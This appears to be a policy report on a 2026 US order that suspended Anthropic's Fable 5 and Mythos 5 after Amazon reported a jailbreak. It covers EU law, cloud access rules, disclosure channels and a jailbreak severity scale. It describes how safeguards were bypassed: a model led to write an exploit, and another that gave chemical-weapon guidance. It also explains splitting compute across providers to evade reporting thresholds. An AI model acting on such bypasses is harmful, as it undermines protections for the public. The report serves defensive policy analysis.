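4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request that the developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept the developer's promise to reduce the risk and make that promise binding.

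A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but can skip this in urgent cases. According to the source at Anthropic, American officials gave the company 90 minutes in June.

Amazon's June finding would have been a weak basis for a complaint. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attack and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require unbreakable safeguards. Amazon would have had to argue that one narrow jailbreak showed Anthropic had failed in those duties. Anthropic would have replied that eight other models could write the same exploit.

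The Act also requires those developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As in California, a company that only sells the model has no such duty.

Under Article 24, EU law requires a distributor of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sets life insurance prices, to immediately inform the system's maker and the authorities if a system it has sold is dangerous. The distributor must also check that the system has the required markings and documents, and stop selling any system it believes breaks the rules. Amazon does not take on these duties by offering Claude on Bedrock, because Claude is a model and not a high-risk system. It might take them on if it resold another company's finished insurance-pricing system built on Claude.

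The high-risk rules will start later than planned. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that most of the rules would start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The delay does not affect complaints about models.

### Cloud companies as regulators' intermediaries

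Most of these channels treat the developer as the main source of information, but some researchers would give cloud companies a much larger role. In an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that cloud companies verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them, and report high-risk ones to the US government. A government that controls only chip sales has little say over a chip once it is abroad, but a cloud provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time.

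In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud companies could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules. They also showed how a provider could do much of this without reading a customer's data, since it already knows from billing how many chips the customer rents and for how long.

Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips for ten million seconds (about 116 days), and each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is 25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in California's law. Training also looks different from everyday use because thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks.

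#### Privacy

Counting chips and hours barely intrudes on customers' privacy, but it could not have revealed the problem Amazon reported. A prompt that gets a model to write an exploit uses little computing power, and a provider can find it only by examining what people send. Anthropic's unpopular 30-day retention rule allowed providers to do that. The privacy argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* is therefore much stronger for tracking who trains a large model than for catching people who misuse a finished one.

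#### Evasion

A customer can avoid a threshold by dividing its work among providers. If the customer in the example used five providers equally, each would see 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Egan warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that newer training methods make this easier because groups of chips need to communicate less. They call the practice "compute structuring", after the way criminals split bank deposits to avoid reports.

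A government could catch some of this by collecting records from every provider and adding them up, which is one reason to verify who really owns each account. This approach would still miss customers who buy their own chips or rent from providers in countries that don't take part. Heim and colleagues accepted that the scheme would need international cooperation to work well.

#### Concentrated power

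The comparison with banks is also limited because a bank does not usually compete with the customers it reports, whereas Amazon trains models that compete with Claude. If the law made Amazon record the size and timing of Anthropic's training runs, Amazon would have an official reason to collect the sort of sensitive information that worried FTC staff. Identity checks on Anthropic would add almost nothing, since Amazon owns part of the company.

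Reporting duties would also strengthen the government that receives the reports. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and let courts review the decision. These safeguards would do little for customers abroad. A Federal Reserve comparison cited by okhodjaev puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity at about 74%, against 14% for China and under 5% for the European Union. The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity, so the true shares could differ by several points. Even so, an American rule for cloud companies would reach users in many countries whose governments had no part in writing it.

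## Why a model is available in one country and not another

City University of Hong Kong offers OpenAI's GPT models to its researchers through Microsoft Azure, according to the university's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI*. OpenAI itself does not serve Hong Kong. Microsoft and OpenAI each have their own rules about where they sell. American law does not explain the difference, because both companies are American.

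Four decisions affect whether a customer can use a hosted model:

1. The developer chooses which countries and companies it will serve.
2. The distributor chooses where to run the model and which customers to accept.
3. The government of the country where these companies are based can restrict what they supply to foreigners.
4. The government of the customer's country can restrict what people there may use or sell.

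A government ban can close every route to a model at once. If the developer refuses a customer, the distributor may still be able to serve that customer, depending on the contract between the two companies.

### OpenAI's models in China

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places not on its list of supported countries. The list left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. China is still missing from OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, where OpenAI warns that it may block accounts used from unlisted places.

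Microsoft said that eligible customers in mainland China could still use OpenAI's models, which ran in Azure regions outside the country, as OODA Loop relayed. Its Hong Kong office gave a similar answer in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*, adding, "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions."

That October, Microsoft closed its Azure OpenAI service to individual developers in mainland China but kept it open to businesses. Microsoft cited regulatory requirements in its notice, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. It is unclear whether Microsoft meant Chinese or American rules.

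The business customers have since become very large. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also buy models through Azure. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* reports that a senior Microsoft executive told sales staff in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue in China had roughly tripled in a year, after growing 400% the year before. If both figures are right, that revenue grew about fifteenfold in two years.

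Microsoft does not have to follow OpenAI's country list because it holds its own licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could try to impose its list on new distributors, but it would have to persuade Microsoft to accept one.

In November 2026 ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mostly to use OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. OpenAI was unhappy with the arrangement and had complained to Microsoft in the preceding months that Chinese companies were distilling its models to build rival ones. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) notes that the people who described these complaints did not accuse ByteDance of distilling OpenAI's models.

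Soon after reports of AI deal talks between Microsoft and ByteDance, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said Microsoft should not sell AI to ByteDance (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Lawmakers also asked Microsoft for a briefing, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies have signed a deal.

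For the Hong Kong researcher, the four decisions work out like this:

| Decision | Directly from OpenAI | Through Azure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's country list | Hong Kong is missing | Does not bind Microsoft |
| Distributor's rules | No distributor involved | Microsoft accepts eligible organisations and runs the model outside Hong Kong |
| American law | No general ban on answering users in Hong Kong | Same |
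| Hong Kong law | No known ban | Same |
| Result | Closed | Open |

This assumes that OpenAI still leaves Hong Kong off its list, as it did in 2024, and nothing suggests otherwise.

Of the four decisions, the one under American law is the most likely to change the Azure result. The Commerce Department could send Microsoft an is-informed letter about GPT, as it did to Anthropic about Claude. The letter's legal basis would be doubtful, but Microsoft would probably comply before disputing it. Congress could give the department a firmer legal basis by passing the House version of the Remote Access Security Act.

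A country's own law can make a service unavailable there. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, although American law and its own policy would have allowed Italians to keep using it.

### How Anthropic's country rules reach the clouds

Anthropic has more say than OpenAI over who buys its models from a cloud company. Anthropic itself sells Claude on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Customers must accept Anthropic's terms, which include its policy on supported countries. AWS also enforces the policy. Its *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?* states that requests from unsupported countries may fail with an error, and that the AWS account and billing address must also be in a supported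 country.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if their ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country such as China. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, and Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law could force them to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operated. Anthropic was also worried about distillation.

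A company may fall under the rule even if its parent's economic interest in it is below 50%. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 80% of a start-up in Singapore. The Beijing company has a 48% economic interest in the start-up (60% × 80%), but it controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so the start-up would very likely fall under the rule.

The ownership rule should also apply on Bedrock, because Anthropic's terms there incorporate its country policy. The rule is harder to enforce than the country list. Amazon can check a billing address automatically, but the address doesn't show who owns the company. Anthropic's terms require customers to help it verify who they are, but Anthropic can't see Bedrock's logs and may not know which customers to ask.

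In practice, the rules seem to keep the large Chinese companies from getting Claude. The Next Web reports that Microsoft sells several developers' models in China but not Anthropic's. ByteDance can therefore buy GPT from Microsoft even though OpenAI would refuse to sell to it. A ByteDance office in Singapore could not lawfully get Claude from either Anthropic or Amazon.

Anthropic's own service and two of the clouds define the permitted customers for Claude models, including Fable 5, slightly differently:

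| | Anthropic's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries? | Anthropic's supported list | The same list | Those where Anthropic offers its models for sale |
| What must be in one of them? | The customer | The source of the request, the AWS account and the billing address | The billing account |
| Who else is excluded? | Companies under Chinese control | The same companies, through Anthropic's terms | Enterprise accounts in South Korea, free trials and student accounts, among others |

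The Bedrock column follows Anthropic's list closely. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Amazon can set further conditions for each Claude model, but that Fable 5 is now open to all Bedrock customers.

The Foundry column comes from instructions that Microsoft published around June 2026. Microsoft warns in them that Anthropic's country policy may also apply, and an answer on Microsoft's support site adds that the offer excludes Russia and Belarus. The South Korean exclusion is the oddest entry, because Anthropic does business in South Korea and had given SK Telecom access to Mythos. A large Korean company with an enterprise Azure account could be shut out of Claude on Foundry while another Korean company bought the same model from Anthropic. Microsoft gives no reason for the exclusion, but a billing or tax problem seems more likely than a security one.

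Customers can also confuse these lists with the lists of regions where a model runs. A model can be available in a country where no data centre runs it. Microsoft told customers to create their Claude projects in Virginia or Sweden, but a company in Spain could use the Swedish region if its billing account qualified. Conversely, people in Sweden could not use Fable 5 in June 2026, even though the country had the machines for it.

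### What the June order did abroad

Americans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else on 12 June only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it could have, a hospital in Leeds would have lost access while a hospital in Boston kept it.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable, as Nolan reports. EGDF, a federation of European games developers, complained that studios had suddenly lost models they used for prototyping, translation and testing. People probably did lose something useful, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or studios can have depended on it. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that Anthropic's other models kept working. A studio could go back to Opus 4.8, which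 it had probably been using the week before.

European politicians were more alarmed by what the order implied for the future. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, made a similar point. In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons", and blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Rennolds (2026) reported many such reactions across Europe within a day of the announcement.

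The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, strongly condemned the decision (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, reporting for the group in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*). The group had already asked for a debate on technological sovereignty, which took place the next day.

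#### When foreign customers got the models back

Foreign users began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, at the same time as Americans.

The listed American organisations and their foreign employees regained access to Mythos 5 first, so a French engineer at an approved company in Texas could use it while a French company could not. The delay also affected other countries, since Anthropic had announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

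The Commerce Department removed the legal obstacle for all of Anthropic's partners on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with the government that day to extend access to its other American partners and its foreign ones. On 1 July it added a note saying that access to both models "is now restored", without mentioning foreign partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved American organisations and said it was unclear whether the EU would follow. Foreign partners therefore probably waited longer than American ones, but the date they regained Mythos 5 is not public.

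Anthropic and the cloud providers have kept access to Mythos 5 restricted since then, so a foreign company that cannot get it today may simply not be on Anthropic's own access list.

### Would the proposed remedies have kept service running?

The Decoder reported that European experts agreed the shutdown was a warning, but not on how to respond. Their proposals address different problems, and most would not have kept Fable 5 running.

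| Remedy | Would Fable 5 have stayed available? | Would another capable model have stayed available? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Europe | No | No extra help |
| Cloud under European legal control | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it hosted non-American models |
| Several clouds selling Claude | No | No extra help |
| Several developers | No | Yes |
| Downloadable models | No | Yes, on machines the customer controls |
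| Home-grown models | No | Yes, but probably a weaker one |

#### Data centres in Europe

Amazon was already serving Fable 5 from data centres in Stockholm. By default, Anthropic may send its business customers' requests to servers in Europe, Asia and Australia as well as the United States, according to its *Where are your servers located?*. Amazon's Stockholm service stopped when Fable 5 went offline elsewhere.

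The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reached the same conclusion three days after the order. According to the paper, hosting data and computing in France might give the government some leverage in negotiations with Washington, but would not stop an American company from switching off an American service. It also warned that new French data centres would do little for French independence if American companies used most of the capacity. Local data centres still help with other problems, such as slow connections and rules about where personal data may go.

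#### Cloud services under European legal control

Lutnick could not pressure the chief executive of a European company that ran Claude on its own servers as easily as he could Amazon's. The company might even have a legal argument for continuing to run the model, based on the Commerce Department's 2014 advice on cloud software.

The host would still have needed Anthropic's permission to use the model. Anthropic had been threatened with criminal penalties and would almost certainly have withdrawn that permission the same evening. A host that kept offering the model would have broken its contract and risked American penalties of its own, because the export rules also cover American items abroad.

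European contracts give customers little protection either. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with Anthropic Ireland under both Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and its Bedrock terms. The Bedrock terms let Anthropic suspend a service it reasonably believes the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. Anthropic Ireland's customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

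American cloud companies have responded to this worry. AWS, for example, runs a European Sovereign Cloud with separate operations in the EU, though Amazon still owns it. In that cloud's documentation, AWS repeats its main list of Bedrock models in *Regional availability by models* and warns that the services there may differ, so it is unclear whether customers could have used Fable 5 on it. If they could, Anthropic would have asked Amazon to stop running the model there too.

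The remedy works better for models developed outside the United States. The June order would not have affected a European cloud company running a European model.

#### Several suppliers

Buying Claude from several clouds would not have helped in June, because all of them lost the model on the same day.

Using models from several developers would have worked much better. If the insurer's Toronto office had already tested its claims program with GPT-5.5, it could have switched that evening. It could also have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 without leaving Bedrock, although that would not help against an order covering everything Anthropic makes. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for losing a model and to consider building in a second one, though he admitted this could be expensive and inefficient (*Thought for the week*). The expense comes mainly from testing,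 because prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, and an insurer has to check the summaries again before relying on them.

The US government can also restrict models from several American developers at once. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, when the controls on Claude ended, that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request. From 26 to 30 June, ordinary customers could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. Both companies' older models remained available, so customers lost only the newest abilities.

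#### Downloadable models

A customer that has downloaded a model's weights and runs them on its own machines can keep using them without anyone's permission. Kimi K2.7, a downloadable Chinese model, could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, according to Anthropic's tests. For that kind of security work, a European company running Kimi on its own servers would have lost little on 12 June.

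It would have lost more on harder tasks, where Fable 5 was well ahead. It would also need chips, electricity and engineers, which would be hard for a hospital or a small games studio to provide. Such customers would probably use a downloadable model through a cloud marketplace, where they could still lose access. AWS, for example, sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock and could remove them if the American government told it to. Unlike with Claude, the customer could then rent machines from a European company and run the same model there.

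A downloaded model also stops improving unless the developer keeps publishing new ones. Governments may interfere with these releases, and the French Council points to talks in Congress about limiting the release of weights. A European government may also hesitate to use a Chinese model in a hospital or ministry, even if nobody in Beijing can switch it off.

#### Home-grown models

A model that a European company trained and ran in Europe would have remained available in June. The French Council considers such models essential and warns against building only applications while leaving the development of the underlying models to others. It wants European governments to reserve part of the computing power in publicly funded AI centres for research on frontier models.

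In June 2026 no European model matched Fable 5 in quality. The Decoder lists a shortage of large data centres and electricity among the reasons Europe's AI companies have fallen behind. Electron Libre, a French news site, wrote that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks the technical results that would make it independent. The French Council names Mistral and AMI Labs as the few French companies where developers can work at the frontier of AI.

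Even a successful European developer would still depend on American technology, since it would probably train its models on Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export controls. An American order restricting those chips could slow work on the developer's next model but couldn't switch off one it had already trained.

For most European customers, the cheapest protection against a repeat of June is to keep a second model tested and ready, preferably a downloadable one that a European company can host. It would not be the best model, but it would keep a claims department or a hospital working during a shutdown. None of the listed remedies would have given customers Fable 5 itself, because only the American government could do that. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* therefore proposes a transatlantic forum where governments and regulators could address such conflicts.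 A forum might have led to a warning or a narrower order in June, but it could not have forced the American government to wait.

### Europe's cloud laws and competition inquiries

In early June, days before the shutdown, the Commission presented a package of technological sovereignty measures to strengthen European cloud infrastructure and chip production. Any new laws in the package need approval from the European Parliament and the member states, which usually takes more than a year, so they are unlikely to be in force by the end of 2026.

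The French Council thought such plans put too much emphasis on supply relative to demand. A European cloud company with new data centres still needs customers, so the Council wants public bodies to favour European suppliers. It also wants rules that make it easier to switch services.

The Commission has been examining the second problem under competition law. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms. It hoped to finish in about twelve months, and it is unclear what it has decided. Designating the two services might make it easier for customers to move their data and programs to a European cloud. That would help a company that wants to leave Amazon, but it would not have given anyone access to Fable 5 in June.

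Trade policy may limit how far the Commission goes. In June, the law firm Steptoe described how American officials treat the Digital Markets Act as a trade barrier. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, had asked in March to reopen talks about the act. If an American trade investigation finds that the EU has discriminated, the US trade representative could respond with broad restrictions on European trade. A European rule meant to reduce dependence on American clouds could therefore hurt European exporters in other industries.

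## How to judge a report from a partner that is also an investor and a rival

Amazon's researchers found a real gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic later trained a new classifier to close it. Amazon also owned roughly 15% of Anthropic and sold competing models. In June 2026, officials had no agreed procedure for deciding how far to trust a warning from a company in that position or when to let the developer respond.

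### Why a partner might go straight to the government

A large cloud partner is well placed to find flaws in a developer's models. Amazon employs skilled security researchers, had Mythos Preview two months before the public could use Fable 5, and runs the copies of Claude on Bedrock. Hackers might also use a jailbroken model to attack the many other companies whose systems Amazon hosts, so Amazon had customers to protect, whatever it thought of Anthropic.

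The developer has reasons to play down a flaw. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers like to boast of how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. Developers may also fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence.

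Both men write from experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Even with his contacts, he finds that developers dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and never guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI might gain work from the reforms the two men want, but that does not explain why xAI never followed up on Barton-Cooper's report.

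Officials can also warn other developers whose models share a weakness, which researchers often cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their paid programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. If Jassy was worried about every developer's models, as unnamed sources said, he had a sensible reason to talk to someone who deals with the whole industry.

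### Why private reports to officials are risky

A rival can mislead officials without saying anything false. Suppose Amazon's researchers spent a week attacking Fable 5 and an afternoon attacking Amazon's own models. Even if every flaw they reported were genuine, officials would conclude that Claude was unusually weak. It is unclear whether Amazon tried the same prompts on its own models. Anthropic's later comparison covered its own models, OpenAI's and Moonshot's, but none of Amazon's.

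Private access also distorts what officials learn. Jassy reached the treasury secretary within a day, while Barton-Cooper could not get a person at xAI to answer an email about chemical weapons. If officials act mainly on calls from chief executives, they will hear first about the flaws that well-connected companies choose to mention, which may not be the worst ones.

Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, because a developer cannot correct evidence that it has not seen.

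Developers may also share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. Developers could also become less open with partners, by giving them new models later or adding contract terms about whom the partners may tell. That would damage programmes like Project Glasswing, which gives companies early access to fix their own systems.

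So far Anthropic has publicly done the opposite, promising officials more information and inviting Amazon to help write a scale for rating jailbreaks. But it did so while trying to get its models back, so its response is weak evidence of how another developer would react.

These are good reasons to control what officials do with a partner's report, but not to forbid partners from making one, because officials would then no longer hear from some of the best testers outside the developer.

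### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Amazon owned about 15% of the company, so it would lose roughly $1.4 billion on paper for every 1% fall in that value. That is probably more than all the cloud marketplaces together earned in fees on Claude in the first half of 2026. Amazon also needed Anthropic to be able to keep paying its computing bills.

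As a competitor, Amazon had the opposite incentive. When a Bedrock customer spends $100 on Claude, Amazon keeps about $16, based on the 2025 average. If the customer switches to one of Amazon's own models, Amazon keeps all $100 but pays to develop and run the model. If the customer leaves for Google Cloud, Amazon loses its $16. Before costs, Amazon's revenue would rise if more than 16% of the lost Claude spending moved to its own models and the rest left AWS.

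In June this gain would probably have been small, because Amazon still earned its fee from customers who went back to Opus 4.8.

Some of Amazon's interests are harder to quantify. It sells cloud services to the government and could earn goodwill by being helpful. It would also have faced awkward questions if hackers had later used a jailbreak it had known about but not reported.

On these figures, Amazon stood to gain more money from Anthropic's success than from its failure, but no published evidence establishes why Jassy raised the finding. He may have feared an attack, wanted to protect Amazon from blame, or seen a chance to slow a competitor. His motive would not affect whether the prompts worked.

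Knowing a partner's interests helps officials decide what to check. If the partner is a rival, they should ask how its own models did on the same test. They should also worry that an investor may withhold findings, because a company with $145 billion in shares at stake has a reason not to report a finding much worse than the one Amazon reported.

### Whom to tell first

Software security has an established custom for this, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker, which traditionally has a few months to fix it before the researcher publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has received such reports, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards.

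For jailbreaks of hosted models, a deadline of days or weeks is more realistic than the months customary for software flaws. A software patch may have to reach millions of machines, whereas Anthropic can update its own servers and send a new version to a few cloud companies. Anthropic trained and released its new classifier in under three weeks, while negotiations were going on.

Threatening to publish a jailbreak prompt is also more dangerous, because anyone who reads the prompt can use it immediately. A partner could instead warn the developer that it will go to the government when the deadline passes.

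For the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a faster option, an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the information confidential for a limited time while the developers worked on a fix.

| | Developer first, with a deadline | Developer and government together | Government alone |
|---|---|---|---|
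| Speed of a repair | Fast if the developer cooperates | Fast, with officials watching | Slow, since officials must pass on the finding |
| Speed of official action | Waits for the deadline | Can start at once | Can start at once |
| Fairness to the developer | High | Fairly high, if it can reply before a decision | Low |
| Risk of leaks | Lowest | Higher, because more people know | Depends on how many officials and rivals hear of it |

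In June, Amazon seems to have told Anthropic about the finding first, but at most two days before it told the government. There was no known agreement on who would check the finding or how long Anthropic had to respond. News of Jassy's warning leaked within two days of the order, but the prompts, which matter more for safety, apparently did not.

For a narrow jailbreak of an ordinary model, telling the developer first is usually enough. Telling the developer and the government at the same time makes more sense for a model like Fable 5, because a complete bypass of its safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos 5, and officials might need to prepare banks or power companies.

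Urgency alone does not justify telling only the government, because a developer can switch off a hosted model faster than officials can draft an order. If hackers are using a jailbreak, the partner should call the developer first. It should leave the developer out only when the warning itself could do harm. For example, the partner might have evidence that one of the developer's employees is selling access to the weights, or that intruders are reading its executives' email. It might also have learned of the flaw from a secret investigation.

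A developer that ignores repeated warnings during an attack is also no longer entitled to more time, though by then it already knows about the flaw. In any of these cases, officials should find someone trustworthy at the developer as soon as they safely can, because they will probably need its help to stop every copy of the model. Nothing published about Amazon's finding describes such an emergency.

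In June, Amazon had a private channel for sharing information about model weaknesses with Anthropic. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, agreed in March 2025 to share this information with each other, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon and Anthropic among its six members in congressional testimony on 4 June, eight days before the order. It is unclear whether Amazon used the channel.

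Outsiders have gained better ways to report flaws since then. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement, and finders may tell other affected developers. They can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but they receive no payment. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Developers do not have to take part, so the tool may have little effect on those that already ignore emailed reports.

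### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Software security teams rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide what to fix first. No equivalent existed for jailbreaks in June. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that it was drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the framework as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

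Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July. SecurityBrief UK reported on it under its new name, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models. A method gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
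- **Breadth** is the number of targets and kinds of attack for which the same method works. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the method into a working attack. A single prompt that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public method gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores 0.

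The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. Anthropic's draft gives several reasons for raising it, such as a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, or one that has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. It is unclear whether the assessor could still raise that finding.

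Anthropic illustrates the capability rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else had found it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

The most recent version appears to be the Frontier Model Forum's proposed CVSS-style rating system, which Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three parts of Anthropic's draft. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all belong to the Forum, so the proposal may have come from their joint work, though this is unconfirmed.

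### Scoring Amazon's report

The scores below come from applying Anthropic's July draft to the published evidence about Amazon's finding. They are estimates of the scores each side would give, based on its public arguments.

| Part of the scale | Published evidence | Anthropic's likely score | Officials' likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit | Zero | Above zero, since the method might achieve more on harder targets |
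| Breadth | Flaws in at least four programs, and an exploit for one flaw | Low | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | Ordinary-sounding questions; number of attempts unknown | Low to medium, since most of the answers were not attacks | High, since the prompts took little skill |
| Discoverability | Amazon found the method within days and did not publish it | Zero or low | High, since others could find it as quickly |
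| Overall | | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-1 or higher |

Capability gain is the deciding factor, because without it the other three factors are irrelevant. The published evidence favours Anthropic, because officials have not released any Fable 5 output that a weaker model could not match. The NSA's check may have shown only that the prompts worked, a point Anthropic accepts.

Officials could still object that the scale rates what a method could do for an attacker, who might get more from it than Amazon's researchers did. To answer this objection, someone would have to try the method on harder software and see whether Fable 5 found flaws that other models missed. Anthropic has not described such a test.

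Katie Moussouris commented that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. This makes the finding look harmless, but also worse on two parts of the scale, because ordinary questions take no special skill and other people might easily think of them too.

Anthropic and officials would also interpret the discoverability rule differently. Amazon was a trusted finder that kept the method confidential, so the draft seems to allow a score of zero. But a hacker could have found the method as quickly as Amazon did. If any of the other companies that contacted officials had found it independently, a zero would be very hard to defend.

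The officials' best argument is that the one exploit in Amazon's report seems to be something Fable 5 was supposed to refuse to write, even though weaker models would have written it. Along with the scale, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Finding a flaw that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic allows much of it. Exploit development is "high-risk dual use", and Anthropic intends to block it.

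Anthropic described the finding as routine defensive work, which fits the list of flaws better than the exploit. An official could accept a CJS-0 rating and still ask for a repair, because the scale measures danger to the world, not whether a safeguard worked.

A shared scale might have helped in June by narrowing the argument to something both sides could test. Lutnick would still not have known how to act on the score, because nobody has agreed what a government should do at each level. The score also depends on who gives it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, and a zero from Anthropic would hardly have reassured an official who already distrusted the company.

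### Safeguards before a restriction

Independent replication would have made the most difference in June. CAISI could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and then on several weaker models. The first test might have taken an afternoon and the second a few days. Instead, the only published comparison came from Anthropic.

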